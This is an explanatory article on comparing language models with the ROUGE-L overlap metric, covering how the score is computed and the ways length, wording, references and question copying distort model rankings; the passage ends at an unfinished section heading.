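# Comparing generative language models with ROUGE-L and on subsets of a test set: what goes wrong and why

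## How two language models are compared with ROUGE-L

ROUGE-L measures how many words a computer-written text shares, in the same order, with a reference. The reference is an answer to the same question that a person, or sometimes another program, wrote beforehand. Chin-Yew Lin of the University of Southern California published ROUGE-L in 2004 to grade automatic summaries. Researchers now use it to decide which of two language models, the programs behind chatbots, answers questions or follows instructions better. It is an overlap metric, a score that counts the words or word sequences an output shares with a reference.

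### One comparison from start to finish

Suppose a researcher wants to know which of two models answers medical questions better. The researcher builds a test set of instances, each consisting of an input, such as "Does the drug lower blood pressure?", and one or more references. Both models answer every instance. A program then scores each output against its reference, from 0 if the two have no words in common to 1 if they match word for word (many papers multiply the score by 100). A model's system score is the average of its scores over all instances, and the researcher judges the model with the higher system score to be better.

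Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reverse KL as Adaptive Entropy Distillation*, ran a comparison of this kind. Their subject was distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one, and they wanted to know which of five training methods produces the best small model. They scored the models on five sets of instructions with ROUGE-L as the primary metric, and also had a language model choose between pairs of answers, a practice known as using an LLM judge. With a small Qwen model as the learner, their own method, AED, came first and a method called AKL came second:

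| Method | Dolly | SelfInst | Vicuna | S-NI | UnNI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AED | 28.99 | 20.01 | 20.96 | 38.69 | 39.10 | 29.55 |
| AKL | 28.68 | 21.16 | 20.29 | 38.29 | 37.69 | 29.22 |

The gap is a third of a point on a scale of 100. If every answer and reference were 20 words long, this would mean one more matching word in about every fifteen answers.

A reader who sees ROUGE-L scores of 29.55 and 29.22 wants to know which model gives better answers. Three separate errors can keep the scores from showing this, and correcting one does not correct the other two.

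ROUGE-L may be the wrong measure of answer quality because it measures only the wording an answer shares with the reference. A good answer that is worded differently can score lower than a bad one that shares many of the reference's words. Scoring more instances makes the average score more precise but doesn't fix this problem.

The sample may be too small. If the researchers had drawn other instances of the same kind, both averages would have been slightly different, and a gap of a third of a point may be no larger than that variation. Statisticians call the typical size of this variation the standard error. The problem would remain even with a perfect metric.

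Or the sample may have the wrong mix of instances. Li and colleagues take a plain average of five benchmark scores, so each benchmark counts for a fifth of the result regardless of its size. If only Dolly, SelfInst and Vicuna are averaged, AKL moves narrowly ahead, 23.38 to 23.32. The ranking changes because the two averages estimate different quantities. The same can happen when a researcher scores a balanced sample, with equal numbers from each group of instances, and treats the result as the full-set score, which is the average over every instance in the test set.

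### The longest common subsequence

The L in ROUGE-L stands for longest common subsequence (LCS). A subsequence of a text is what remains after deleting any number of its words and keeping the rest in order. For example, "the drug pressure" is a subsequence of "the drug does not lower blood pressure", but "pressure drug" is not, because its words are in the wrong order. The LCS of two texts is the longest subsequence that both contain, and its words need not be adjacent in either text.

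Take that sentence as the reference:

> the drug does not lower blood pressure

The reference is "the drug does not lower blood pressure". One model answers "the drug does lower blood pressure", which is false. Another answers "it has no effect on blood pressure", which is faithful to the reference. The false answer is the reference without "not", so their longest common subsequence (LCS) is all six words of the answer. The faithful answer shares only "blood pressure" with the reference, so its LCS is two words long.

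For longer texts a program cannot try every deletion, since a text of n words has 2ⁿ subsequences. It fills in a table instead. Each cell holds the length of the LCS of two openings: the first i words of the reference and the first j words of the output. Google Cloud's *Evaluate Summarization* gives the rule for filling it:

- If i or j is 0, the cell holds 0.
- If word i of the reference equals word j of the output, the cell holds 1 more than the cell diagonally up and to the left.
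- Otherwise it holds the larger of the cell above and the cell to the left.

The rule works because matching words can always extend the best match of the two shorter openings. When the words differ, at least one of them plays no part at the end of the match, so the program can drop it and take over a result that it has already worked out. For the false answer the table looks like this, with the reference running down the side and the row and column of zeros left out:

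| | the | drug | does | lower | blood | pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **the** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **drug** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **does** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **not** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **lower** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **blood** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| **pressure** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The bottom right cell gives the length of the longest common subsequence, 6. The row for "not" is the same as the row above it because the output lacks that word. Leaving out "not" reverses the meaning of the sentence, but it lowers the score exactly as much as leaving out any other word would. The amount of computation grows with the product of the two lengths, so a pair of 300-word texts needs 90,000 cells, which a computer fills in a moment.

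### Precision, recall and the F-score

A raw LCS length would favour long texts, so ROUGE-L divides it by the length of each text in turn:

- Precision P = LCS length / number of words in the output
- Recall R = LCS length / number of words in the reference

Precision is low when the output contains much that the reference lacks, and recall is low when the output leaves out much of the reference. The F-score joins the two into one number:

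F = (1 + β²) × P × R / (R + β² × P)

The constant β sets the weight of recall relative to precision. When β = 1, they have equal weight and the formula simplifies to 2PR / (P + R), which is the version of ROUGE-L most readers will see.

For the false answer, precision is 6/6 = 1 and recall is 6/7, so F = 12/13, or 0.92. For the faithful answer, precision and recall are both 2/7, so F is also 2/7, or 0.29. On a test set made up of such pairs, a model that reverses the medical claims would score much higher than one that states them faithfully.

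Users have not agreed on β. Lin reported in *ROUGE* that the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a series of summarisation contests sponsored by the US standards agency NIST, set it so high that only recall counted. The contests asked for summaries of a set length, such as about 10, 50 or 100 words, so a system had little to gain from padding. A language model's answer can be any length, and if only recall counted, an answer that copied the reference and added ten pages of other text would still score 1. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (2015), which describes a test set of image captions, uses β = 1.2, which gives recall slightly more weight than precision. *Out of the BLEU* (2022), a study of metrics for computer code, uses β = 1. The false answer about the drug scores 0.86 with recall alone, 0.91 with β = 1.2 and 0.92 with β = 1. These small differences are the same size as the gaps that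 papers report between models.

Lin's example shows why a score might take word order into account. The reference is "police killed the gunman", and the candidates are "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police". Each candidate shares one pair of neighbouring words with the reference, "the gunman", so counting shared word pairs gives them the same score. ROUGE-L gives the first candidate 0.75 and the second, which reverses the roles, 0.5.

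Lin also acknowledged that ROUGE-L counts only one longest match and ignores whatever else the texts share. "The gunman police killed" contains both halves of the reference in the wrong order, and it scores 0.5, the same as "the gunman kill police". ROUGE-L also doesn't distinguish a match in one unbroken run from a match scattered over the sentence. Lin's package therefore included two related metrics, ROUGE-W, which gives extra credit for unbroken runs, and ROUGE-S, which counts all pairs of words that appear in the same order. Neither became as common as ROUGE-L.

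### Several sentences, several references

The score described so far treats a text as one string of words. Lin called it the sentence-level score and defined another for whole summaries. For the summary-level score, the program finds the LCS of each reference sentence with every sentence of the output, then counts the words of the reference sentence that appear in at least one LCS. In Lin's example, the reference sentence is w1 w2 w3 w4 w5. Its LCS is w1 w2 with one output sentence and w1 w3 w5 with another. Together these cover w1, w2, w3 and w5, so the count is four. The program adds up the counts for all reference sentences and divides the total by the length of the reference for recall and by the length of the output for precision.

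The choice between scoring a text as one string and scoring it sentence by sentence matters most when the output has the right content in a different order. Suppose the reference is "the drug is safe" followed by "it does not lower blood pressure", and the output has the same two sentences in reverse order. Scored as one string, the texts have an LCS of 6 words out of 10, so the score is 0.6. Scored sentence by sentence, all 10 words match and the score is 1. Google's *rouge-score 0.1.2* (2022), a widely used software package, calls the first version rougeL and the second rougeLsum. rougeLsum splits sentences at line breaks, so if neither text has any, it also gives 0.6. "ROUGE-L" in a paper may refer to either version.

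Some test sets provide several references for each instance because a question can have more than one good answer. Lin's rule is to score the output against each reference and keep the best score. Lin's package instead left out each of the M references in turn, took the best score over the remaining M − 1, and averaged the M results, which made it possible to compare systems with people. With two references, this is the average of the two scores. TorchMetrics' *ROUGE Score*, another package, lets the user choose between the best score and the average. *Microsoft COCO Captions* takes the highest precision and the highest recall separately over all references, so one score can combine the precision from one reference with the recall from another.

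If the example has a second reference, "the drug has no effect on blood pressure", the faithful answer matches six words of it and scores 0.80 against it, while the false answer scores 0.57. Under the best-score rule, the faithful answer rises from 0.29 to 0.80 but still scores lower than the false answer, which gets 0.92. Under the averaging rule, the faithful answer gets 0.54 and the false answer 0.75.

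### ROUGE-N and BLEU

Papers often print ROUGE-L next to two older kinds of overlap metric, which count n-grams, unbroken runs of n words. ROUGE-N, in Lin's definition, is a recall score:

ROUGE-N = n-grams of the reference that also occur in the output / all n-grams of the reference

ROUGE-1 thus counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbours. Present-day packages also compute precision and an F-score for them. With β = 1, the false answer about the drug has a ROUGE-2 of 0.73 and the faithful one 0.17, so switching from ROUGE-L to ROUGE-2 does not rescue the comparison. BLEU, which IBM researchers developed for machine translation, starts from precision. For each n from 1 to 4 it takes pₙ, the share of the output's n-grams that occur in a reference, and counts no n-gram more often than it appears in any single reference. It then multiplies the geometric mean of the four shares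 by a brevity penalty BP, because precision alone would reward very short outputs:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP is 1 if the outputs are longer than the references, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the length of the references and c is the length of the outputs. *Neural Models for Source Code Synthesis and Completion* (2024) explains that standard BLEU adds up the counts over the whole test set before dividing, and that a BLEU score for a single sentence easily drops to zero. Both answers about the drug score zero because neither contains four successive words of the reference. By contrast, the ROUGE-L program scores each instance and then averages the scores, so a two-word answer counts as much toward the system score as a two-hundred-word answer.

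### Why the same output gets different scores

The formulas don't specify what counts as a word or when two words are the same. Software needs rules for both, and these rules differ between packages.

Stemming strips word endings so that related forms match. The Porter stemmer, the standard program for English, turns "killed" in Lin's reference into "kill", which raises the score of the candidate "police kill the gunman" from 0.75 to 1. Google's package offers stemming as an option. Hugging Face's *Metric Card for ROUGE* documents a wrapper around Google's code that many researchers use, in which stemming is off by default.

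Tokenisation, the cutting of text into words, can also change the score. Suppose the false answer about the drug ends in a full stop and the reference does not. A program that discards punctuation still finds six matching words and gives a score of 0.92. A program that cuts only at spaces treats "pressure." and "pressure" as different words, so it finds five matches and gives 0.77. Hugging Face's wrapper ignores capitalisation and lets users supply their own tokeniser, as recommended in the card for languages outside the Latin alphabet.

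Lin's original Perl program could also remove about 600 stopwords (common words such as "the" and "of") before counting. On one set of multi-document summaries from 2001, removing them raised the correlation between ROUGE-1 and human scores from 0.48 to 0.86. Google left the option out of its package, partly because the old list included numbers and the names of days and months, and partly because its licence was unclear.

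According to Google, some Python versions of ROUGE give different results from Lin's original program, so their scores are hard to compare with published ones. Google wrote its own package to reproduce the original results, and *Out of the BLEU* describes the results of the two as identical. That can be true only for the options that Google carried over. Google's package has no option to remove stopwords, for example.

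When one paper scores both models with the same program, many of these effects are the same for both models, though they don't have to be. If one model writes in lists and the other in paragraphs, line breaks will change rougeLsum only for the first. Across papers, a ROUGE-L of 0.31 from one group and 0.30 from another is no evidence about the models unless both groups used the same package with the same settings.

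### From summaries in 2004 to instructions in 2026

Lin built ROUGE to save labour. Even a simple manual evaluation at DUC, with a few questions about language and content, would have taken more than 3,000 hours of human work. The full name is Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation, because the metric was meant to stand in for human judges of how well a summary conveys the gist of a document. A 100-word news summary has a limited set of names, places and events to mention, so two good summaries of the same article will share a fair number of them.

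According to the history in *NLG Evaluation* (2026), by 2010 reviewers expected BLEU in any paper on machine translation and ROUGE in any paper on summarisation. Researchers who worked on generating text from data still insisted on human evaluation, and they could already cite studies in which such metrics had proved unreliable for their task.

ROUGE is still common in summarisation research. Casola, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Should Not Ignore Variation*, looked at the 21 papers with "summarization" in their title at the 2024 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) and found ROUGE in 71% of them. They attribute the appeal of such metrics to simplicity, low computing requirements, reproducibility and easy transfer to other languages. *ModeX* (Choi and Li, 2026), for instance, reports ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L for summaries of news articles. Malin,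 Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025), in *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models*, found that n-gram metrics are still popular for checking whether a model's output matches the facts in its source, despite well-known problems.

ROUGE-L is also common in open-ended generation, which is more surprising because a task there has many acceptable answers that differ in wording, content or length. Its use is a convention in distillation research. Li and colleagues use it, as does *EGAD* (2026), which compares distilled models on five sets of instructions, one of them a 500-instance subset of a larger collection, and also reports a score from GPT-4. *SRA* (2026) reports ROUGE-L on four sets of instructions and one of dialogue summaries. Outside distillation, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) studies how far a model's answers change when someone rewords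 the instruction. It defends its choice of ROUGE-L over giving the model a fixed list of answers and checking which one it ranks highest. It argues that people do not use these models that way, and that a fixed list can hide the sensitivity to wording that the study set out to measure. Both points are good reasons to let a model write freely, but weaker reasons to grade what it writes by word overlap.

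In the broadest count, *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (2026), Yang, Feldhus and colleagues used several language models to extract the evaluation methods from 14,171 papers at four conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then analysed the 3,334 papers that dealt with the thirty most common text-generation tasks. About 95% of these used automatic metrics. The share using LLM judges rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, while the share using human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%. Researchers typically added newer metrics without dropping the old ones, and BLEU and ROUGE remained primary indicators.

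### Checking the metric against people

Lin checked ROUGE against human scores that DUC had collected for the summaries of competing systems, comparing each system's average ROUGE score with its average human score. The system-level correlation summarizes such a comparison by measuring how closely a metric's scores for a set of models follow human scores for the same models. Each model contributes one data point, however many instances its scores are averaged over.

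ROUGE-L had a correlation of 0.99 with human scores on 100-word summaries of single documents from 2002, with 14 systems and 295 summaries per system. On the 2001 data, with 12 systems and 149 summaries per system, the correlation was 0.83 with one reference and 0.86 with three. The correlations were lower for 100-word summaries of several documents, between 0.49 and 0.65 over three years of data, and Lin wrote that ROUGE-L did not work well there. Lin suspected that the human averages were unstable because there were so few summaries, often about 30 per system.

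In these tests, human judges scored how much of one human-written summary a system's summary covered. Like ROUGE, they measured agreement with a reference, but they compared meaning, whereas ROUGE matches spelling. A high correlation with their scores supports using ROUGE-L to estimate content coverage in news summaries. It is only weak evidence about whether ROUGE-L can be used to distinguish a helpful answer to an open question from a misleading one.

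Lin's figures are Pearson correlations, which measure how nearly the points fall on a straight line. Someone who only wants to know which model is better cares about order, and Kendall's tau measures order directly. Take every pair of models and ask whether the metric and the human judges put the same one ahead. With no ties,

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

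Tau runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. The share of pairs on which two rankings agree is (1 + tau) / 2, so a tau of 0.6 means that they agree on 80% of the pairs. Casola and colleagues use the same statistic to compare two rankings that come from one metric with different references.

Three invented models are enough to show how it works:

| Model | Average human grade (1 to 5) | Average ROUGE-L |
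|---|---|---|
| A | 4.2 | 0.27 |
| B | 3.9 | 0.29 |
| C | 3.1 | 0.22 |

People prefer A to B, A to C and B to C. ROUGE-L also scores C lowest, so it matches the human preference on two of the three pairs, but it scores B above A. Tau is therefore (2 − 1) / 3, or 0.33. The Pearson correlation for the same six numbers is 0.85, about what Lin found for ROUGE-L on the 2001 single-document summaries, but choosing the best model by ROUGE-L would still give B instead of A, the model people prefer.

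## Why shared words miss the quality of open-ended answers

The two answers about the blood pressure drug are made up, so they show only that ROUGE-L can go wrong. Researchers have found the same kinds of error in real test sets, and some are large enough to lift a model from near the bottom of a ranking to the top. The errors have four main causes: a good answer may use different words from the reference, a bad answer may differ from it by a single word, the score depends on the answer's length, and an answer earns credit for words copied from the question.

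### Good answers in other words

ROUGE-L gives no credit for a synonym. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) describe a question that asks for one element a topographic map shows. The reference answer is "Relief" and the model answered "Elevation". They treat the two as equivalent, but the model's answer scores 0 because it shares no words with the reference.

Grammar, like synonyms, can keep similar answers from matching. Arabic attaches the word for "the" to the noun, so "book" and "the book" are written as two different words. In their paper on *BALSAM*, a test of Arabic language models, Al-Matham, Darwish and colleagues (2025) found that such pairs count as mismatches.

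Two good answers to an open question may also make different points. In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) studied ELI5, a test set of questions such as "What causes traffic?" from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Each question has about 12 human answers on average. Even the two most similar human answers to each question had a ROUGE-L of only 26.2 out of 100, averaged across questions. The score may be low partly because Reddit users can read earlier answers and may try not to repeat them.

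The problem is smaller when an answer consists mostly of names, since there are few ways to write a name. *CUS-QA* (2025), a test of local knowledge, reports a system-level correlation above 0.85 between ROUGE-L and human judgements of correctness, and attributes it to the many names in the answers.

Differences in wording can change how models rank, because models write in different styles and so lose different numbers of points. *Candidate-Constrained Retrieval-Augmented Generation for LongEval-RAG* (2026) compares systems that look up documents before they answer. Two of the systems search in effectively the same way but get different ROUGE-L scores. The paper attributes this difference mainly to how the final answers are worded. It infers this from the design of the systems and does not test it separately, but it is hard to see another explanation.

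### Small changes that reverse the meaning

In another of Janiak and colleagues' examples, the question is how many episodes a season of *Grey's Anatomy* has. The reference answer is "24 episodes" and the model answered "23 episodes". One of the two words matches, so the wrong answer scores 0.5, while "Elevation", which they accept as right, scores 0.

In longer texts, a serious error lowers the score far less than that. Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues (2026), in *Objectify, Don't Delete*, measured the drop for clinical notes, which software now often drafts for doctors from a recording of the consultation. They planted one defect at a time in 40 reference notes. The eleven kinds of defect included an invented normal examination finding and a doctor's assessment misplaced in the patient's history. They scored each otherwise unchanged note against the original, so an unaltered note would have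 scored 1. No reference metric, ROUGE included, changed by more than 0.037. LLM judges, each looking for one specific defect, found the planted ones with a median recall of 0.95, but they did much worse on misplaced text that clinicians had marked in real notes.

The scores hardly moved because one sentence is a small part of a note. The 40 notes contain 1,878 sentences, or about 47 each. If someone adds one false sentence of average length to a note, recall stays at 1 and precision falls to 47/48. The F-score therefore drops by about 0.01, to 0.99, whether the false detail is harmless or dangerous.

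A harmless change of wording can easily lower the score more than any of the eleven defects did. If a writer replaces one word in twenty with a synonym throughout the note, the LCS shrinks by 5% and the score falls to 0.95.

### Length

With β = 1, the F-score has a simpler form. If the output has n words, the reference has m and their LCS has L, then

F = 2L / (n + m)

Each extra word in the output adds 1 to the bottom of this fraction, and adds 2 to the top only if it lengthens the LCS. An extra word therefore raises the expected score only if its chance of lengthening the LCS is greater than L / (n + m), which is half the current score. For an answer that scores 0.24, that chance must be above 12%.

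Whether adding words to an answer raises its ROUGE-L score depends on how much of the reference is still unmatched. A long reference is full of common words such as "the" and "of", and an extra sentence will usually match some of them. If the reference is a single word that the answer already contains, every further word lowers the score. Janiak and colleagues asked a model when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, with "1813" as the reference. The model's 12-word answer, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813", scores 2/13, or 0.15.

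On ELI5, where the references are long, longer answers score higher. When Krishna and colleagues cut their own system's answers to the first tenth, about 18 tokens (words or pieces of words), they scored 17.4. The first four tenths scored 22.9, and the full answers, about 187 tokens long, scored 24.4. Cutting an answer also removes content, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of length. Length raises the score mainly when it adds new words, since repeating the first tenth until it was as long as the full answer raised the score only from 17.4 to 18.2.

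Short references favor short answers. In *RECOM*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) put 11,528 questions from AskReddit, another Reddit forum, to five models with 7 to 10 billion parameters. They told each model to stay under 50 words, scored its answer against every direct reply people had posted, and kept the best match. The human replies average 19 words.

| Model | Average length in words | ROUGE-L |
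|---|---|---|
| Falcon3-10B | 15.1 | 21.78 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.9 | 21.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.3 | 18.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.8 | 17.38 |
| Granite3.1-8B | 32.4 | 16.72 |

The two models with the shortest answers lead by three points on ROUGE-L. Ranking all five models by brevity alone gives the same order as ROUGE-L for eight of the ten pairs. This is unsurprising given how ROUGE-L is calculated. If the reference reply has 17 words, the median length, a 12-word answer with five matching words scores 0.34, but a 33-word answer needs nine matching words to score at least as high.

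The terse models may also give better answers, and there are no human ratings to check this. But Krishnappa and colleagues checked how length affects BERTScore, a metric that compares words by meaning instead of spelling. After they removed the effect of answer length from its precision score, the largest difference between two models shrank from 0.63 standard deviations to 0.09. Unmatched words also lower precision in ROUGE-L, so length probably explains much of the ROUGE-L ranking too.

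In BALSAM, which does have human ratings, Al-Matham and colleagues tested 22 models on Arabic tasks. They scored everything except translation with rougeLsum, the version of ROUGE-L that scores a text sentence by sentence. A small model, SILMA-9B, came first with an average of 0.33, far ahead of much larger ones. This looked wrong to them, so they read a sample of the outputs and found that SILMA-9B's answers were much shorter. When the answer to a question was "Paris", it gave only that word, while other models wrote 25 words or more. A correct 25-word answer scores at most 0.08 against a one-word reference.

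Three people then rated how correct every model's answers were on about 20 questions from each category. SILMA-9B fell from first place under rougeLsum to 18th under the human ratings, while DeepSeek V3 rose from 16th to fourth. An LLM judge that scored the whole test set put SILMA-9B 17th, so the small number of human-rated questions does not explain its fall. The correlation between rougeLsum and the human ratings averaged 0.11 over the 13 categories. In creative writing it was −0.51, so models with higher rougeLsum scores tended to get worse ratings from people.

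Al-Matham and colleagues also tried to remove the padding by having a language model extract the short answer from each output and scoring only that. For question answering, the scores' correlation with human judgements rose from 0.34 to 0.81, which is good evidence that the extra words had been lowering the scores of correct answers. For summarisation, where there is no short answer to extract, the correlation fell from −0.39 to −0.75. The average over all categories rose only to 0.33, so length was one of several problems.

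The most extreme disagreement comes from image captions. Leavitt, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency*, compared 14 models that describe pictures, using 4,870 images with three human captions each. Instead of ROUGE-L, they used content-word precision, which is the share of distinct nouns, verbs and other content words in a model's caption that also occur in at least one of the human captions. This metric ignores word order and does not measure recall. They also had an LLM judge break each model caption into factual claims and check how many the human captions supported, leaving out claims that the human captions did not address.

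Qwen3.5-4B had the lowest word precision of the 14 models, 0.313, and the highest precision under the judge, 0.879. Its captions averaged 5,229 characters and included planning notes, such as a reminder to identify the main subject. Every content word in these notes counted against the model unless a human caption also contained it. The judge skipped the notes because they contain no claims about the picture. Qwen3.5-4B's captions had seven times as many characters as those of another model, InternVL3.5-4B, but only 1.35 times as many claims. Across the 14 models, the rank correlation between caption length and the error rate implied by word precision was 0.94, so ranking the models by word precision was close to ranking them by caption length.

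The judge compared the captions with human-written ones, not with the images, though the researchers checked 200 of its verdicts against the images by hand. Qwen3.5-4B's first place also depends on how one adds up the verdicts. When the researchers counted the captions in which at least 70% of the claims had support, one of their own models scored 96.4% and Qwen3.5-4B scored 93.2%. By either method, Qwen3.5-4B does not belong in last place. The researchers work for DatologyAI, which builds models that write briefly, so they had no incentive to make a wordy competitor look good.

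### When ROUGE-L decides which answers are correct

Some studies label an answer correct if its ROUGE-L score is at least 0.3 and a hallucination, meaning a fluent but false statement, if the score is lower. Researchers use these labels to test hallucination detectors, which are programs that try to spot false answers without being given the correct answer. If the labels are wrong, researchers can choose the wrong detector.

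An answer that contains the whole reference scores F = 2m / (n + m), which reaches the pass mark of 0.3 only if the answer is no more than about 5.7 times as long as the reference. If the reference is one word, even a correct answer fails when it is longer than five words.

Janiak and colleagues tested the effect on two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with three sets of factual questions. They labelled every answer twice, once with ROUGE-L and the 0.3 pass mark and once with GPT-4o mini as an LLM judge. In half of the tests the prompt simply asked for an answer as brief as possible. In the other half it also contained five examples of short answers. The percentages of answers labelled correct were:

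| Test set | Examples in prompt | Llama, ROUGE-L | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Llama, judge | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | no | 24.2 | 7.8 | 43.2 | 39.0 |
| SQuAD | no | 20.2 | 5.8 | 25.0 | 25.3 |
| TriviaQA | no | 58.8 | 29.0 | 71.1 | 64.8 |
| NQ-Open | yes | 28.1 | 20.9 | 29.2 | 35.8 |
| SQuAD | yes | 22.0 | 16.0 | 18.3 | 22.6 |
| TriviaQA | yes | 63.7 | 53.8 | 69.4 | 69.7 |

Llama scores higher than Mistral on ROUGE-L in all six rows, and its score is three times as high on NQ-Open without examples. Mistral is ahead in four rows by the judge's labels. Two of those leads are only 0.3 points and mean little, but the other two are 6.6 and 4.3 points. Adding examples to the prompt nearly tripled Mistral's ROUGE-L score on NQ-Open, while its score under the judge fell slightly. The examples had taught it the expected format, which raised its ROUGE-L score without making more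 of its answers correct. ROUGE-L can also be too lenient. On SQuAD with examples, more of Llama's answers counted as correct under ROUGE-L than under the judge.

Janiak and colleagues compared detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen false answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen correct one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. One common detector is perplexity, which is high when the model gave its own words a low probability. For Mistral on NQ-Open, the AUROC of perplexity was 0.852 with ROUGE-L labels and 0.584 with the judge's labels.

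This is the largest fall in AUROC among the six detection methods that Janiak and colleagues compared. They divided the difference by the lower value to get the study's headline figure of 45.9%. As a share of the original 0.852, the fall is 31.5%, which is still enough to turn an apparently good detector into a poor one. For Llama on TriviaQA, however, the AUROC of the perplexity detector rose from 0.733 to 0.789.

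They then tried a detector that measures only the answer's length. With ROUGE-L labels and no examples in the prompt, it beat all six detection methods they had compared, for both models, on the average of the three test sets. For Mistral, its AUROC was 0.908 with ROUGE-L labels but 0.644 with the judge's labels, well below the best method's 0.712. False answers did tend to be longer, so length is somewhat related to error, but the gap between the two scores shows that the detector mostly predicts the ROUGE-L labels. In another test, they duplicated sentences in Mistral's answers, which adds no facts, and the measured AUROC on NQ-Open rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

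All of this assumes that the judge's labels are better than ROUGE-L's. To check, the researchers had three people grade 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open questions. In the main text they say they chose the answers at random, with a "balanced representation" of cases in which ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed, but in the appendix they say they deliberately picked cases of disagreement to study how ROUGE-L fails. Either way, disagreements were more common in this sample than they would be in ordinary use.

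Precision and recall have a different meaning in these results. Precision is the share of answers the method flagged as false that people also judged false, and recall is the share of false answers that the method flagged.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 0.736 | 0.957 |
| ROUGE-L, pass mark 0.3 | 0.401 | 0.957 |

These figures fit a sample in which people judged 70 of the 200 answers false. ROUGE-L flagged 167 answers as false and the judge flagged 91, and each flagged 67 of the 70. So ROUGE-L missed only three false answers, but it also flagged 100 answers that people accepted. The figures also rule out a sample made up entirely of answers on which ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed, because exactly one of them would then have flagged each false answer and their recalls would add up to 1.

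In the abstract of the published version, Janiak and colleagues report that ROUGE has high recall and "extremely low precision", which agrees with the table. The text next to the table reverses this, describing high precision and many missed hallucinations. The 0.401 supports their choice of the judge over ROUGE-L where the two conflict, but because of how they chose the sample, it doesn't estimate how well ROUGE-L does on ordinary answers.

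### Copying the question

An answer usually needs some of the words in the question. If the question is how jellyfish function without brains or nervous systems, most answers will mention jellyfish, brains and nerves. An output that just repeats the question therefore gets ROUGE-L credit for these words without answering it.

In the drug example, ROUGE-L scores a repeat of the question higher than a faithful answer. The question was "Does the drug lower blood pressure?" and the reference was "the drug does not lower blood pressure". Repeating the question scores 0.77, because five of its six words match the reference in order. The faithful answer, "it has no effect on blood pressure", scores 0.29.

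Krishna and colleagues tried this on ELI5 in 2021. They pasted each question five times in a row and scored the result as if it were an answer. The repetition makes the text longer, and it also gets around the rule about word order, since the LCS can take one word from the first copy and an earlier word from the second. As another worthless baseline they gave each question a random answer from the training data, which was almost always off the subject. They compared both with human answers and with systems that look up documents before answering, including a well-known one called RAG. On the validation set, the part of the data for which they had the human answers, the scores were:

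| Answer | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Krishna and colleagues' system | 24.4 |
| Longest human answer | 21.2 |
| Question copied five times | 20.0 |
| BART + DPR | 18.5 |
| Random training answer | 16.2 |
| RAG | 16.1 |

Copying the question scored higher on ROUGE-L than two real systems, and a random answer scored as well as RAG. On the separate test set, copying scored lower, at 16.9, but still above RAG's 14.1.

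Krishna and colleagues' own system topped the public leaderboard at the time, and its answers scored higher on ROUGE-L than human answers did. The researchers showed volunteers a question with the system's answer and the longest human answer, in random order, and asked which answered the question better. The volunteers chose the human answer in 68% of 203 ratings and the system's in 14%, and rated the rest as ties. Most were computer science students who often didn't know the subject, so they were not ideal judges of factual accuracy. Some said afterwards that both answers were often fluent but one drifted off topic.

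The comparison is slightly unfair to the human answers, because each could only be scored against other people's answers, and Reddit users may avoid repeating each other. That might explain a small deficit in ROUGE-L, but not why the volunteers preferred the lower-scoring answers by almost five to one.

About 13% of the nouns, names and numbers in the system's answers also appeared in the question, against 8% for human answers. The documents the system looked up made almost no difference. When the researchers replaced them with random Wikipedia pages, ROUGE-L went from 24.4 to 24.2, and the volunteers had no strong preference between the two versions. A reader of the leaderboard would naturally have assumed that the system led because it used documents better.

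The text generators in these older systems had fewer than 500 million parameters, and their long answers tended to repeat themselves. Current models write far better, so the 68% to 14% result does not show how people would rate them against Reddit users. The metric's weakness does not depend on the age of the models, since pasting a question five times requires no model.

### Little room between bad answers and good ones

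On ELI5, a random off-topic answer scored 16.2 out of 100 on ROUGE-L and the longest human answer scored 21.2, so only about five points separated an irrelevant answer from a decent human one. Copying the question as the answer scored 20.0, only 1.2 points below the human answer.

The narrow range is a problem because ROUGE-L responds to many things besides quality. If one model's answers are better than another's by a tenth of the distance between the irrelevant answer and the human one, that model scores only half a point higher on ELI5. Krishna and colleagues' system lost 1.5 points when they cut its answers from 187 tokens to 74, so the worse model could score higher just by writing longer answers. The gap of a third of a point between the two distillation methods, AED and AKL, came from other test sets, but a gap of that size on ELI5 would be about 7% of the range.

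The range is not much wider for the newer models in RECOM. To find the bottom of the scale, Krishnappa and colleagues shuffled each model's answers so that each question was paired with an answer to a different one. These mismatched answers, which have the same lengths and style as the real ones, averaged 12.3, while the real answers scored between 16.7 and 21.8. Every model scored higher than the mismatched answers, so ROUGE-L can separate answers to the right question from answers to the wrong one. But the best model's lead over the worst, 5.1 points, is about as large as the worst model's lead over the mismatched answers. Three LLM judges that graded the same five models on 1,000 of the questions found only weak differences between them, whereas the ROUGE-L gap, taken at face value, would mean an enormous difference in quality.

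## How the reference texts change the score

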